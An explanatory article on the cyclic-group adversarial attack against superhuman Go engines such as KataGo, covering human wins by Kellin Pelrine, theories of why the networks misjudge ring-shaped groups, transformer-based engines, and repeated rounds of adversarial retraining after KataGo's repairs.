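Pelrine worked out the strategy by studying the adversary's game records, then played it by hand. According to *Human games*, none of the wins involved any other computer help.

Pelrine is ranked 6 dan, near the top of the amateur scale, which usually stops at about 7 dan. Press accounts of such games tend to call the human an amateur, a word that also covers beginners. Pelrine is some 22 grades above the adversary, which is ranked 17 kyu, and each grade corresponds to roughly one stone of head start. A 6-dan amateur would still normally lose to a strong professional, and would have practically no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game.

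| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a bot built on KataGo | normal games on the KGS server | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | bot starts with nine extra stones | won |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 had no connection with the research team. It held the rank of 9 dan, the highest on KGS, and was the strongest bot available there at the time. Pelrine captured the ring even in the one game he lost to it, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

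The nine extra stones are a handicap, normally given to the weaker player before the game starts, and nine is the customary maximum. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with this head start would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. Here the engine, by far the stronger player, received the stones and lost. One captured ring can cancel an enormous lead, which helps explain the result. In sample games, the automated adversary gave away most of the board and still beat KataGo by roughly 90 to 170 points.

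When Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits, it was using a network that David Wu had trained for a tournament. The team expected this network to be at least as strong as the 2022 network that the adversary attacked. KataGo is already superhuman at a few hundred visits, so 100,000 was not a weakened setting, although the adversary had also beaten it at ten million.

These samples are small. Fourteen wins in 15 games are compatible with a long-run win rate of about 68% to almost 100%, and six wins in nine games with a rate of 30% to 93%. The number of attempts at 100,000 visits isn't reported, so the wins there show that the attack can succeed but not how often. Small samples matter less than usual here, because even a few wins need an explanation when a 6-dan amateur should win none of these games.

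It is less clear how good a player has to be to carry out the attack. The adversary succeeds with a novice's general skill, but it also has 600 visits of search and a copy of its opponent's network. A person has to replace both with reading and judgement. Tony Wang, the novice on the team, beat the adversary, but that is a different task from beating KataGo. The published wins against engines all come from one strong amateur.

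Wang and colleagues list other, independent human wins with the cyclic attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai (a research engine descended from Leela Zero) and Tencent's FineArt. A player who posts on the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them a nine-stone head start.

### Does the attack carry over to other engines?

Leela Zero is an open-source engine that volunteers trained to reproduce AlphaGo Zero. It uses the same general method as KataGo, but a different network and different training games. Wang and colleagues trained their automated adversary only against KataGo, then tested it on other engines without further training. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

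Even a 6% win rate against a superhuman engine is too high for a player as weak as the adversary. One participant in the LessWrong discussion with Wu nevertheless saw these numbers as a failure next to the 97% against KataGo, and concluded that the problem lay in one particular engine.

The Elo formula gives an idea of how strange the result is. A player who wins a share $p$ of games against an opponent should be weaker by

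$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{p}$$

points. For $p = 0.061$ this comes to about 475 points, and for $p = 0.035$ to about 576. Wang and colleagues assume elsewhere that ELF would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which puts it about 380 points or more above that player. An adversary 576 points below ELF would then be within about 200 points of the best human in the world, yet novices beat it. Now run the formula the other way. Suppose the real gap between a novice and ELF is 2,000 points, which is a cautious guess. The novice should win about one game in 100,000. The adversary won about one in 29.

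So the adversary triggers some flaw in each engine, but the win rates alone don't show that it is the same flaw. Pelrine's wins and a direct check by Wu are evidence that it is. Wu gave Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo (another independent reproduction of AlphaZero) test positions containing large rings, and all three misjudged them badly, much as KataGo did. The participant who had blamed one engine withdrew the claim.

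The adversary did much worse against Leela Zero and ELF partly because its search predicted their replies as if they were KataGo, and those predictions were often wrong. The team ran the test this way because connecting the search to the other engines' networks would have taken a lot of extra programming, and they weren't sure that better predictions would have helped much. Wu attributes most of the drop to training. The adversary had been trained to steer KataGo into rings, and other engines have different habits, which may make a ring easier or harder to bring about. He expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would beat them consistently too. Results from KataGo's own history fit this prediction. The adversary trained against the 2022 network also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a very early one.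 An early version of the adversary could beat that very early checkpoint, but its methods did not work well on the later ones.

Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, while the program won about one in 16. The conditions may have differed, so the comparison isn't exact. A plausible reason for the gap is that Pelrine understood the trap itself and could adjust when a different engine took a different route into it, while the program had learned which moves lead KataGo there. The same adaptability separates the cyclic attack from most earlier tricks against Go programs. Players had long known that they could replay the key part of a game a bot had once lost. Engines also used to misplay ladders and a long, complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Developers had dealt with those weaknesses one at a time. In the LessWrong thread, a member of the team said the cyclic attack was,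 to their knowledge, the first to consistently beat top programs using substantial search, without repeating set sequences.

The human wins also weaken the original attack's assumption that the attacker has a copy of the victim's network. The adversary needed a copy of KataGo's network to run it as often as it liked. Pelrine had no access to the opposing bots' networks and did not need thousands of games against them. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one. The human wins against FineArt are an example.

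### The argument over the word "superhuman"

If a strong amateur can beat the best engines at will, it seems odd to keep calling them superhuman. The LessWrong essay *There Are (Probably) No Superhuman Go AIs* took that position. Its original title described Go as "un-solved". Readers objected that Go had never been solved, because a solved game is one whose outcome under perfect play is known. The author changed the title but kept the argument.

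The main objection was that calling the defeat of KataGo a human victory hides the fact that a program did the hard part. On this view, the program found the winning strategy, using between 7% and 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo, and humans then carried it out.

The author replied with a comparison to chess. Someone about to play Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would study his games with a computer. If the computer found a refutation of one of Carlsen's favourite openings and the player won with it, the player would still get the credit, as they would if the line came from a friend or a book. Players win by knowing things their opponents don't, wherever they learned them.

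The critic then imagined a perfect simulation of Carlsen, which a player could consult millions of times while training a program to find Carlsen's weaknesses. At some point, the critic argued, the player would no longer be the one winning. The author disagreed, because nobody can memorise a tree of millions of variations. The player would have to learn something short and general from the program, as students do from a human coach, and then understand it well enough to apply it in positions the program never showed.

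But the author also conceded that if the program had discovered that two silly opening moves would make Carlsen have a stroke, playing them would not count as beating him at chess. This concession seems more important than the argument about credit. The author also did not expect Carlsen to have any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit. Exploiting any pattern in his play that a person could understand would probably take another top grandmaster.

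KataGo does have such a weakness. Strong humans often lose to prepared opponents, but it is unusual that the winner can play the rest of the game badly. Carlsen would also stop playing the opening after a loss or two, while a released engine keeps the same network and makes the same mistake with the same kind of ring in the fifteenth game.

The source of the computing power also matters less than the critic suggests, because it was used to find the attack, which had to be done only once. Pelrine could learn the attack from the game records without GPUs, and people who learned it later needed only an explanation.

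The two sides mostly agree on the facts but use "superhuman" differently. The engines are superhuman by a wide margin if the word describes their results against opponents who are trying to play good Go, but not if it has to hold against every opponent, including one who plays worse Go to set a trap. The essay's title is too strong under the first meaning and about right under the second.

### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

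Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026, apparently through ordinary play rather than the attack.

The conditions heavily favoured Shin, who started each game with two handicap stones. For the deciding game, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on the South Korean news agency Yonhap, puts this head start at 18.5 points and his initial chance of winning at 99%. Shin had five hours of thinking time, followed by 30-second overtime, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports.

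Shin lost the first game anyway, resigning after 245 moves on 17 July, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026). Shin won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July and the third by 11.5 points on 21 July, taking the match 2–1.

His plan was to protect the head start. In the second game he chose the Flying Dagger, the opening that had once confused engines, because its long sequence settles a large part of the board early. That leaves a stronger opponent less room to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. In the third game he mostly avoided fighting. He attacked at move 80, built up a large area from the top of the board to the centre, turned it into territory and counted carefully to the end.

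None of this sounds like the cyclic attack, and the scores are also evidence against it. An engine that loses a large ring typically loses the game by roughly 100 points. Margins of 4.5 and 11.5 fit a player who began about 18 points ahead and lost part of that lead. By then KataGo had also been training on ring positions for more than three years, though with mixed success.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had done that three years earlier. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, claims more narrowly that Shin's win in the second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and adds that he received a two-stone handicap.

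Shin's result is still a real achievement. 观察者网, citing Yonhap, reports that before the match the Go world generally thought a human victory was unlikely and that even one win would be a success. It also cites the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which reported that KataGo had dominated earlier games against professionals at the same handicap. But the match supports the ordinary claim that KataGo is stronger than any human. Shin, the best player in the world, had two stones and far more time, yet lost one game of three and had a close call in another. Pelrine, who is much weaker than Shin, gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won.

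### Three ways to measure robustness

A rating can't describe this difference, since it averages over opponents who play normally. Tseng and colleagues therefore needed another way to say what a robust Go engine would be. In image recognition there is a standard definition. A classifier $f$ is robust on a picture $x$ if its answer stays the same for every picture close to it:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

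In Go, a single stone can change who is winning, and a good engine should change its answer when that happens. The standard for image classifiers, that slightly changing a few pixels shouldn't change the answer from cat to dog, therefore doesn't carry over. Tseng and colleagues use three measures instead.

**Human robustness** means that no opponent, human or machine, can cause the engine to make a game-losing blunder that a human would not. Shin's wins, at least as the reports describe them, don't show that KataGo lacks it, because KataGo lost by small margins to a strong player with a head start. Pelrine's wins do show this, because KataGo let him capture a ring that an amateur who knew the attack would almost always have saved.

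**Training-compute robustness** means that training an adversary that beats the engine takes a lot of computing power. An early version of the cyclic adversary, which could beat KataGo's patched 2022 network when the network played without search, took 164 GPU-days, about 1% of the compute used to train the network itself. The final version, which could also beat the network with deep search, took 14% by Wang and colleagues' estimate and 10% by Tseng and colleagues'. The argument for self-play at the start of the project implied a figure near 100%. If KataGo's developers had used twice as much compute for training and left the flaw in place, these percentages would have halved, but the adversary would have taken the same compute to train. The measure also covers only the compute needed to find the attack. Once someone has published the game records, a player like Pelrine can use the attack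 with no training compute.

**Inference-compute robustness** means that the engine can efficiently overcome a weakness by computing more during the game. Tseng and colleagues present it as the more speculative of their measures. KataGo does well on it against the earlier pass attack, which stopped working at 32 visits, but badly against the cyclic attack, which still won most games at ten million visits. The definition includes "efficiently" because unlimited search would eliminate every weakness.

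An engine can score very differently on these measures. The pass attack took about 20 GPU-days to train, far less than the cyclic attack, so it makes KataGo without search look worse when measured by the compute needed to train an attack. But a fraction of a second of extra search defeats the pass attack, while a person can use the cyclic attack against an engine that searches 100,000 positions a move.

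## Why do the networks misjudge groups of stones that form a ring?

Searching 100,000 positions per move does not save the ring, because the network scores most of those positions wrongly. The first engines that lost to the attack all used convolutional networks, according to the project's page *Vision transformer*. The best-known explanation, from KataGo's creator David Wu, is based on how such a network moves information across the board.

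### Counting liberties from stone to stone

Each layer of a convolutional network computes a set of numbers for every point on the board, using only the previous layer's numbers for the 3×3 square centred on that point. Information therefore travels at most one point per layer and needs at least 18 layers to cross a 19×19 board. Wu compares this to a game of telephone.

No 3×3 square contains the whole of a long group, so the network needs a way to count the group's liberties across many squares. Wu thinks training would naturally arrive at a simple method, in which running totals pass along the connected stones. In his example, a stone receives a total of three liberties from the east and touches one more itself, so it passes a total of four to the west. It also receives a total of one from the west, so it passes two to the east. Totals don't pass through enemy stones. Each stone's own liberties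 plus the totals arriving from all sides equal the number of liberties the whole group has.

Passing liberty totals from stone to stone works for a group that branches like a tree, because each liberty has only one route to any given stone. In a ring, a total can return to where it started and go round again, so the same liberties can be counted more than once.

Here is an invented illustration. Nobody has measured a circuit like this inside KataGo. Take a chain of sixteen black stones with six liberties. Six of the stones touch one liberty each, and the last stone touches none. Follow only the totals that travel forwards along the chain. If stone $i$ touches $\ell_i$ liberties, the total $m_i$ arriving at it after $t$ layers follows the rule

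$$m_i(0)=0, \qquad m_i(t+1)=m_{i-1}(t)+\ell_{i-1}$$

In an open chain, the first stone has no stone before it, so it receives no total. The total arriving at the last stone rises to six and stays there. If the chain instead forms a ring with the same six liberties, the last stone's total feeds into the first stone, and the same liberties are counted again.

| Layers | Total at the last stone, chain | Total at the last stone, ring |
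|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 32 | 6 | 12 |
| 48 | 6 | 18 |

An error of this size would change the engine's play. Suppose the white group inside Black's ring has eight liberties. Whichever group runs out of liberties first dies, so if the ring has six, Black is losing the race and has to save it some other way, whereas with twelve Black would be well ahead and could play elsewhere, as KataGo does. KataGo's hand-made inputs stop at three liberties, so the network gets an exact count only when the ring is nearly lost. That would fit the collapse in its win estimate just before the capture.

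To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties each total already includes, or which part of the ring the total has passed through. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn. The layers also don't share weights, so training has to teach each step of the relay separately. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can span them, they appear constantly, and the network needs to recognise them anyway to count eyes.

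KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a volunteer's network with only six blocks, which has too few layers to take in the whole board and may be unusually weak with very large groups and capturing races. A standard block has two convolutional layers, so six blocks can carry information a distance of about twelve points. Short reach doesn't explain the mistake in the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, which has 40 blocks, or roughly 80 such layers. That is enough for information to travel five times around a sixteen-stone ring. If Wu is right, a deep network makes this mistake because its reach is long enough for the count to go all the way around the ring and repeat.

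Besides passing numbers between neighbours, KataGo's network uses global pooling, which summarises the board in averages and maximum values and makes them available at every point. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that AlphaZero's original network had no component that could take in the whole board at once, and that adding one made KataGo much stronger. Global pooling helps the network judge such things as who is ahead or whether there is a ko threat in the opposite corner. But the network can't tell from an average over the board which stones connect to which, so it is unsurprising that global pooling did not fix the problem with rings.

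### How good is the evidence?

The LessWrong essay about superhuman engines expresses doubt that Wu's theory fully explains the error, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied with edited versions of a position in which KataGo misjudges a group that forms a closed ring around enemy stones. In the edited versions, the enemy stones are still surrounded, but the surrounding group no longer links back to itself, and KataGo consistently judges these positions correctly. It made no difference whether the group's liberties were mostly on the outside or shared with the surrounded stones.

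These edits provide the best evidence for the theory because they change the loop and leave most of the tactics unchanged. They show that the closed loop triggers the error, but not that the network counts liberties twice, since any method that fails only on loops would give the same results. Differences in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute, reportedly appear at layer 26, which would help locate the error but not explain it.

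The networks probably compute something messier than a sum of empty points. A commenter on *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model*, an essay about Leela Zero's network, expects such networks to track something closer to "fighting liberties", the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of them an eye, and the opponent can't safely fill the other without first making a connection. Capturing the group takes three moves, so it has three fighting liberties. The six and twelve in the illustration stand in for a fuzzier quantity of this kind. Haoxing Du, who studied how Leela Zero's policy network works, wrote in the same discussion as Wu that one group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress.

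Two results from the attacks are hard to explain with a strict version of the theory. In the game that Pelrine analysed, the ring was still missing a stone when KataGo made its fatal mistake, so a count couldn't have gone all the way around it. The network may treat two stones as connected when the opponent can't realistically cut them, as a human player would, but that is an extra assumption. Also, a version of the adversary from earlier in its training beat KataGo without search by capturing huge groups that usually weren't rings. So the networks seem to have some trouble with very large groups that are short of liberties, and a closed loop makes it much worse.

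Wu was more than 70% confident in the looser claim that the networks misjudge these groups mainly because of the combination of a convolutional network and a shortage of examples, even if the details of the relay are wrong.

He estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He writes that a notable case comes up in professional Go only every few years and is usually news. A method that fails only on such rings would therefore work in more than 99.9% of games, so training would do little to replace it with something more complicated.

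Nobody has published a count of rings in self-play games, and professional games are an imperfect guide. If rings were as rare in self-play as in professional games, at most about 57,000 of the 57 million games used to train the 2022 network would have contained one. Wu had another reason to think rings were rare in self-play. After KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play games with rings already on the board, the network's judgement of many of them changed dramatically within two months. If rings had been anywhere near that common before, the network should already have been learning from them.

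### The two-headed dragon

To judge a group, the network has to assess its liberties and also distinguish real eyes from false ones. In the Go Magic interview, Wu describes a rule of thumb for identifying real eyes that fails on rings.

An eye is false if the stones around it are not all safely connected, so that the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill the eye. To spot one, players look at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls at least two of them, the eye is usually false. If the opponent controls fewer, it is usually real. (At the edge of the board the rule is stricter.)

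In this invented position X is Black, O is White, and the white stones on the outside are safe.

```
O O O O O O O O O O O
O O X X O O O O O O O
O X . X X X X X X O O
O X X O O O O O X O O
O O X O . O . O X O O
O O X O O O O O X X O
O O X X X X X X . X O
O O O O O O O X X O O
O O O O O O O O O O O
```

Black's two eyes are the dots at the upper left and lower right. Black is alive, even though by the rule of thumb both eyes are false, because White holds two of the four points diagonal to each. The black stones form two chains, one running along the top and down the right side, the other down the left side and along the bottom. Both chains touch both eyes, so Black never has to fill either one. If White plays in one eye, each chain still has a liberty in the other, so White captures nothing and the new stone has no liberties.

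Go players call this kind of group a two-headed dragon, and its survival depends on the loop. If a black stone in the middle of the top side were white instead, the upper chain would be split into two pieces with one eye each. White could then capture a piece by playing in its eye, and the whole black group would be dead.

People misjudge ring-shaped groups too, but Wu says they usually pick up the idea quickly once someone explains it. A network trained on very few such groups applies what it learned from ordinary ones.

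In this example, though, the rule makes a living ring look dead, whereas in the attack KataGo treats a dying ring as safe. The dragon therefore can't directly explain KataGo's confidence in those games, unless the network is misjudging the eyes of some other group in the fight. It is better evidence for Wu's more general claim that several methods that work on ordinary groups stop working when a group closes into a loop. Double-counted liberties better explain why KataGo thinks the dying ring is safe.

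### Replacing the convolutions

If the errors come from passing numbers between neighbours, a network that doesn't depend on this might avoid them. Larger kernels, which let each layer draw on more than a 3×3 square, reportedly did not help. Tseng and colleagues went further and replaced the convolutional core with a vision transformer, a design borrowed from image recognition. Wu had said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

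A transformer combines information through attention. For each position $i$, a layer computes a weighted average of information $v_j$ from every position $j$ on the board:

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_n \exp\left(q_i\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

The vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ are computed from the previous layer using learned weights, and $d$ is the dimension of $q$ and $k$. Distance on the board does not limit the attention weights $a_{ij}$, so a liberty on the far side of a ring can affect a stone within a single layer.

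The new engine learned through AlphaZero-style self-play. Its training took a reported 563 GPU-days, about 2.6% of what Tseng and colleagues estimate for KataGo's 2022 network. It needed a lot of search to make up for having less training. The team used games against KataGo to estimate its rating at 3877 with 32,768 visits per move, level with the highest human rating on record.

*Vision transformer* also reports the engine's games against people. A version on the KGS server ranked among the top players and beat several KataGo bots. With 65,536 visits, the engine beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang by 12 points. It lost its first game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening. KataGo's developers had fixed that weakness with hand-made positions, which the new engine's training data did not include. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, and the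 engine won by four points. These three results fit the estimate of strong professional play, but they are too few to establish a rating.

The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer engine at 512 visits, far below its win rate against KataGo. It also won few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which are both convolutional, so its low win rate here is weak evidence that transformers resist the attack better than convolutional networks.

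The team then trained the adversary further, against the transformer engine itself. The adversary won 78% of its games against the engine at 65,536 visits, more search than the engine had needed to match the best humans.

In one of these games, the adversary began a group in the centre at move 17 and finished it by move 49. The engine surrounded that group, closing a ring of stones around it at move 248. Seven moves later the engine captured the stones inside, which usually saves a ring. The adversary then built a new group in the empty space. By move 283 the engine could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

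Pelrine also beat the transformer engine by hand, again at 65,536 visits. He deliberately gave his surrounding stones plenty of liberties, so the engine had to detect the danger early to counter it. The engine could no longer save the ring after move 208, and it resigned at move 244.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the root cause and suspect the self-play training that all these engines share. The conclusion about convolutions is well supported, since an engine without a convolutional core lost to the same kind of attack. But the experiment does not rule out Wu's relay as the source of KataGo's errors, because two kinds of network can fail on the same positions for different reasons. A transformer might also learn a similar relay. Attention can reach a distant liberty in one step, but the network still has to identify which stones belong to the group, and that may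 take several steps from stone to stone.

In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, the LessWrong post that announced these results, Gwern, who had suspected convolutions, accepted the result but thought that the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. Wu replied that it was still a cyclic attack and that the particular variant probably meant little. An adversary that has found one kind of ring that works gains nothing by searching for others, and there are a great many kinds. The ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and have a big eye, a small eye or none. The stones inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may also be in a capturing race with a group outside it, and any of these groups may have liberties that depend on a ko.

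Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. Wu argues that too little of what a network learns from those races carries over to rings, and that rings are too rare for it to learn about them separately. This version of his explanation no longer depends on convolutions and makes the transformer result much less surprising.

### A network with both kinds of layer

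One later result suggests that the type of network matters. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) introduces ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks, which pick out local shapes, with transformer blocks, which relate distant parts of the board.

Mixing transformer and convolutional blocks seems to matter for playing strength. In tests on a 9×9 board with six-block networks, the best mixture won about 61% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with about 55% for an all-convolutional network and about 40% for an all-transformer one.

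For the full board, the team compared two ten-block networks, one purely convolutional and one with three transformer blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players. The test of rings used 24 recorded games between the original cyclic adversary and KataGo. First, each network predicted who would own the ring stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the one with transformer blocks. That is a large improvement but still not a good score, because a network that answered 0 every time would score exactly 1 if the right answer is always 1 or −1.

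The team then had each network resume each of those 24 games against the adversary 30 times, starting with the ring already on the board. The adversary's success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. Since the two networks had the same training games and number of blocks, the difference is decent evidence that transformer blocks help with rings. The mixed network also predicted the outcome of ladders, which can stretch across the whole board too, with 80% accuracy, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

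This result is much weaker evidence that ResTNet can resist the attack. The adversary had learned to beat KataGo and had no chance to find ResTNet's own mistakes. The transformer engine of Tseng and colleagues also did well against that adversary, then lost most of its games to a retrained one. A freshly trained adversary can choose which kind of ring to build and keep trying until something works. In this test, the starting positions were fixed and all came from games against a different engine.

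The 720 games also started from only 24 different positions. The published margin of about three percentage points reflects chance variation across repeated games from those positions, but a different set of rings could shift the result by more. The full-board networks learned from human games, so the test doesn't show how a mixed network trained by self-play would do. Ju and colleagues suggest trying other adversarial strategies in future work.

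### KataGo's new transformers

KataGo has since also moved to transformers, mainly for strength and efficiency. According to KataGo's updates, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version to support them. The developers described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On 25 August they announced that self-play was switching to transformers, and the strongest reliably rated network on the site is now a transformer. In September they said that training problems were probably still holding these networks back.

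AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, adopted the strongest of the new networks and reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. But the company is describing its own product and gives no figures. Neither its announcement nor KataGo's updates mention cyclic groups, and as of early December 2026 no one seems to have published a test of the new networks on them.

Transformer networks may still be vulnerable despite their greater strength, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when it lost to the attack. Testing them on a few ring positions from old games wouldn't settle the question. KataGo's training has included such positions since December 2022, so a good score might come from the extra examples rather than the transformer. To separate the two, someone would have to train a convolutional network on the same games and then train a new adversary against each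 network.

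## Did training on cyclic positions repair KataGo?

In mid-December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's public training run so that a tiny share of its self-play games started in the middle of a cyclic attack. The reward and the rest of the training loop stayed the same. Over the next year and a half, researchers trained new adversaries against three of the resulting networks.

### Starting games from rings

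Wu chose the positions by hand from games that Wang and colleagues' adversary had played in training and testing. KataGo then played both sides from each position to the end of the game and learned from these games as usual. Nobody labelled the rings as safe or doomed, so the network still had to learn this by playing, but rings now decided games often enough for it to learn from them.

In a message to other Go programmers on 15 December 2022, Wu described spending hours on contrasting examples, where the same group has different numbers of liberties, or different numbers of eyes that look false but are real. The contrast matters because a network trained only on dying rings could wrongly learn that every ring dies. Wu estimated that roughly 0.08% of games were affected, and did not know whether so few would have any effect. The small share was meant to protect KataGo's strength in normal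 games. According to Tseng and colleagues, it later grew to a few tenths of a percent, as online players found other rings that fooled the engine.

### The original adversary stops winning

Training on the new positions worked against the adversary they came from. At 200 visits, the last 60-block network from before the change had lost all 50 games to it. Wang and colleagues then tested the adversary against a 60-block network from May 2023. The adversary won 118 of 2,000 games when that network played without search, none of 50 at 32 visits and none of 400 at 1,600 visits.

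KataGo's developers were training networks of three designs on the same self-play games, and all three improved against the adversary at about the same rate for a given amount of data. That suggests the new positions caused the improvement, regardless of network design.

The team also looked inside the network, comparing nine checkpoints of the 40-block design, centred on the one they had attacked. Only the last two had trained on rings. Given a position with a ring, these two differed far more from the attacked network than the other checkpoints did. The clearest change was in a few channels at layer 26, where each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The same channels change in the older network when swapping one stone's colour breaks the ring. So the training seems to have altered how the network handles rings in particular, though this doesn't show that it learned a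 general method for judging them.

The repair also took very little computing. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training used about 2,800 GPU-days between the last network before the change and the May 2023 network. If between 0.08% and 0.3% of that went into games with rings, those games used about two to eight GPU-days. Training the adversary had taken 2,223 GPU-days.

### A different ring for the May 2023 network

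The original adversary had never trained against a network that had itself been trained on cyclic positions. Wang and colleagues therefore gave it more victim-play against such networks, raising the victim's search in steps to 2,048 visits.

After another 1,155 GPU-days, the adversary won 188 of 400 games, or 47%, against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won seven of 40, or 17.5%. The second sample is small, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 33%.

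The adversary still won by capturing rings, but the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. The adversary had also become weaker against the unrepaired 2022 network, winning 56% of its games at 4,096 visits, down from 97%.

At this stage there was reason for optimism about the repair. The attacker's extra training had used half as much compute as the whole original run and had achieved a much lower win rate. The team stopped because of a conference deadline, and a rough reading of the trend suggested that a win rate above 90% would take about 10,000 GPU-days, almost 40% of the compute used to train the May 2023 network. They thought it plausible that far more training on rings could make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical.

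### The networks of December 2023 and May 2024

KataGo kept training on cyclic positions, so its later networks can be used to test that idea. Tseng and colleagues measure the amount of this training by how much data the run had produced since December 2022. By that measure, the December 2023 network had received 3.3 times as much as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much.

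To attack the December 2023 network, the team continued training the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, using a series of new KataGo checkpoints over several months. This took another 1,098 GPU-days. The adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Its group inside the ring had nearly the same distinctive shape every time, whereas the original adversary's had varied more. The team suspect that training on rings had left fewer weaknesses, so the adversary had to stick closely to one that remained.

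In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from these games to its training. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network, a faster decline than after the first repair.

The team then trained the adversary from the May 2023 contest against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, the adversary won 75% of its games when the network used 4,096 visits and 56% when it used 65,536. It was still improving when the team stopped training it. Its attack used a bigger, oblong ring, which was apparently different enough from the earlier training examples to beat the network. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, includes a game in which the network, using 65,536 visits, closed such a ring at move 198 and made it impossible to save. The adversary captured the ring at move 233 and won by 120.5 points.

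| Network under attack | Its training (GPU-days) | New training for the adversary (GPU-days) | Adversary's total as a share of the network's | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 21,681 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 25,888 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
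| May 2024 | 41,511 | 293 | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The shares in the table include all the training that an adversary inherited from earlier versions, which is the fair measure for someone starting from nothing. For someone who already has the older adversary, the May 2024 attack took about 0.7% as much training as the network itself did.

The rising win rates don't mean that KataGo became easier to exploit, because each one shows only how well one attacker did, and a better attacker might have won more. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained against that earlier network won 27%. The researchers guess that the earlier adversary had a slow training schedule and happened to settle on a kind of ring that was hard to improve.

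Still, the results suggest that ordinary amounts of extra ring training do not make attacks too computationally demanding to carry out. The May 2024 network had much more of this training than the May 2023 network, yet beating it took only a quarter as much additional compute. Deeper search also remained a poor defence. Tseng and colleagues increased the victim's search while it played against either the adversaries or a copy of itself with fixed search. The victim needed more search to overcome the strongest cyclic adversaries than to overcome the copy.

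### Human wins against the repaired engine

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the unrepaired engines by hand, also beat the December 2023 network with both of the newer cyclic attacks. He studied the adversaries' games beforehand and had no computer help while playing. Tseng and colleagues report no human games against the May 2023 or May 2024 networks.

In the first attack, Pelrine failed more than 20 times against the network at 512 visits before he won. He could get KataGo to build the ring, but it kept responding to the danger in time. In the game he won, he threatened at move 277 to cut off a long tail of the ring, a large and natural capture, and the same move took away one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him capture the tail. It still had a considerable lead and could have saved the rest of the ring on its next turn by capturing some of the stones inside, but it played elsewhere.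 It also misplayed the critical move when the team gave it 4,096 visits.

Pelrine found it much easier to win with a bigger ring. He succeeded on his third attempt, this time against the network at 4,096 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, he aimed for a large ring with an eye and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, as he had against the transformer engine. At move 142 the network played an odd defensive move, as if it had partly detected the threat. It made its losing mistake at move 232, when it could have attacked one of the surrounding groups. That attack could have led to a seki and left the network time to save the ring.

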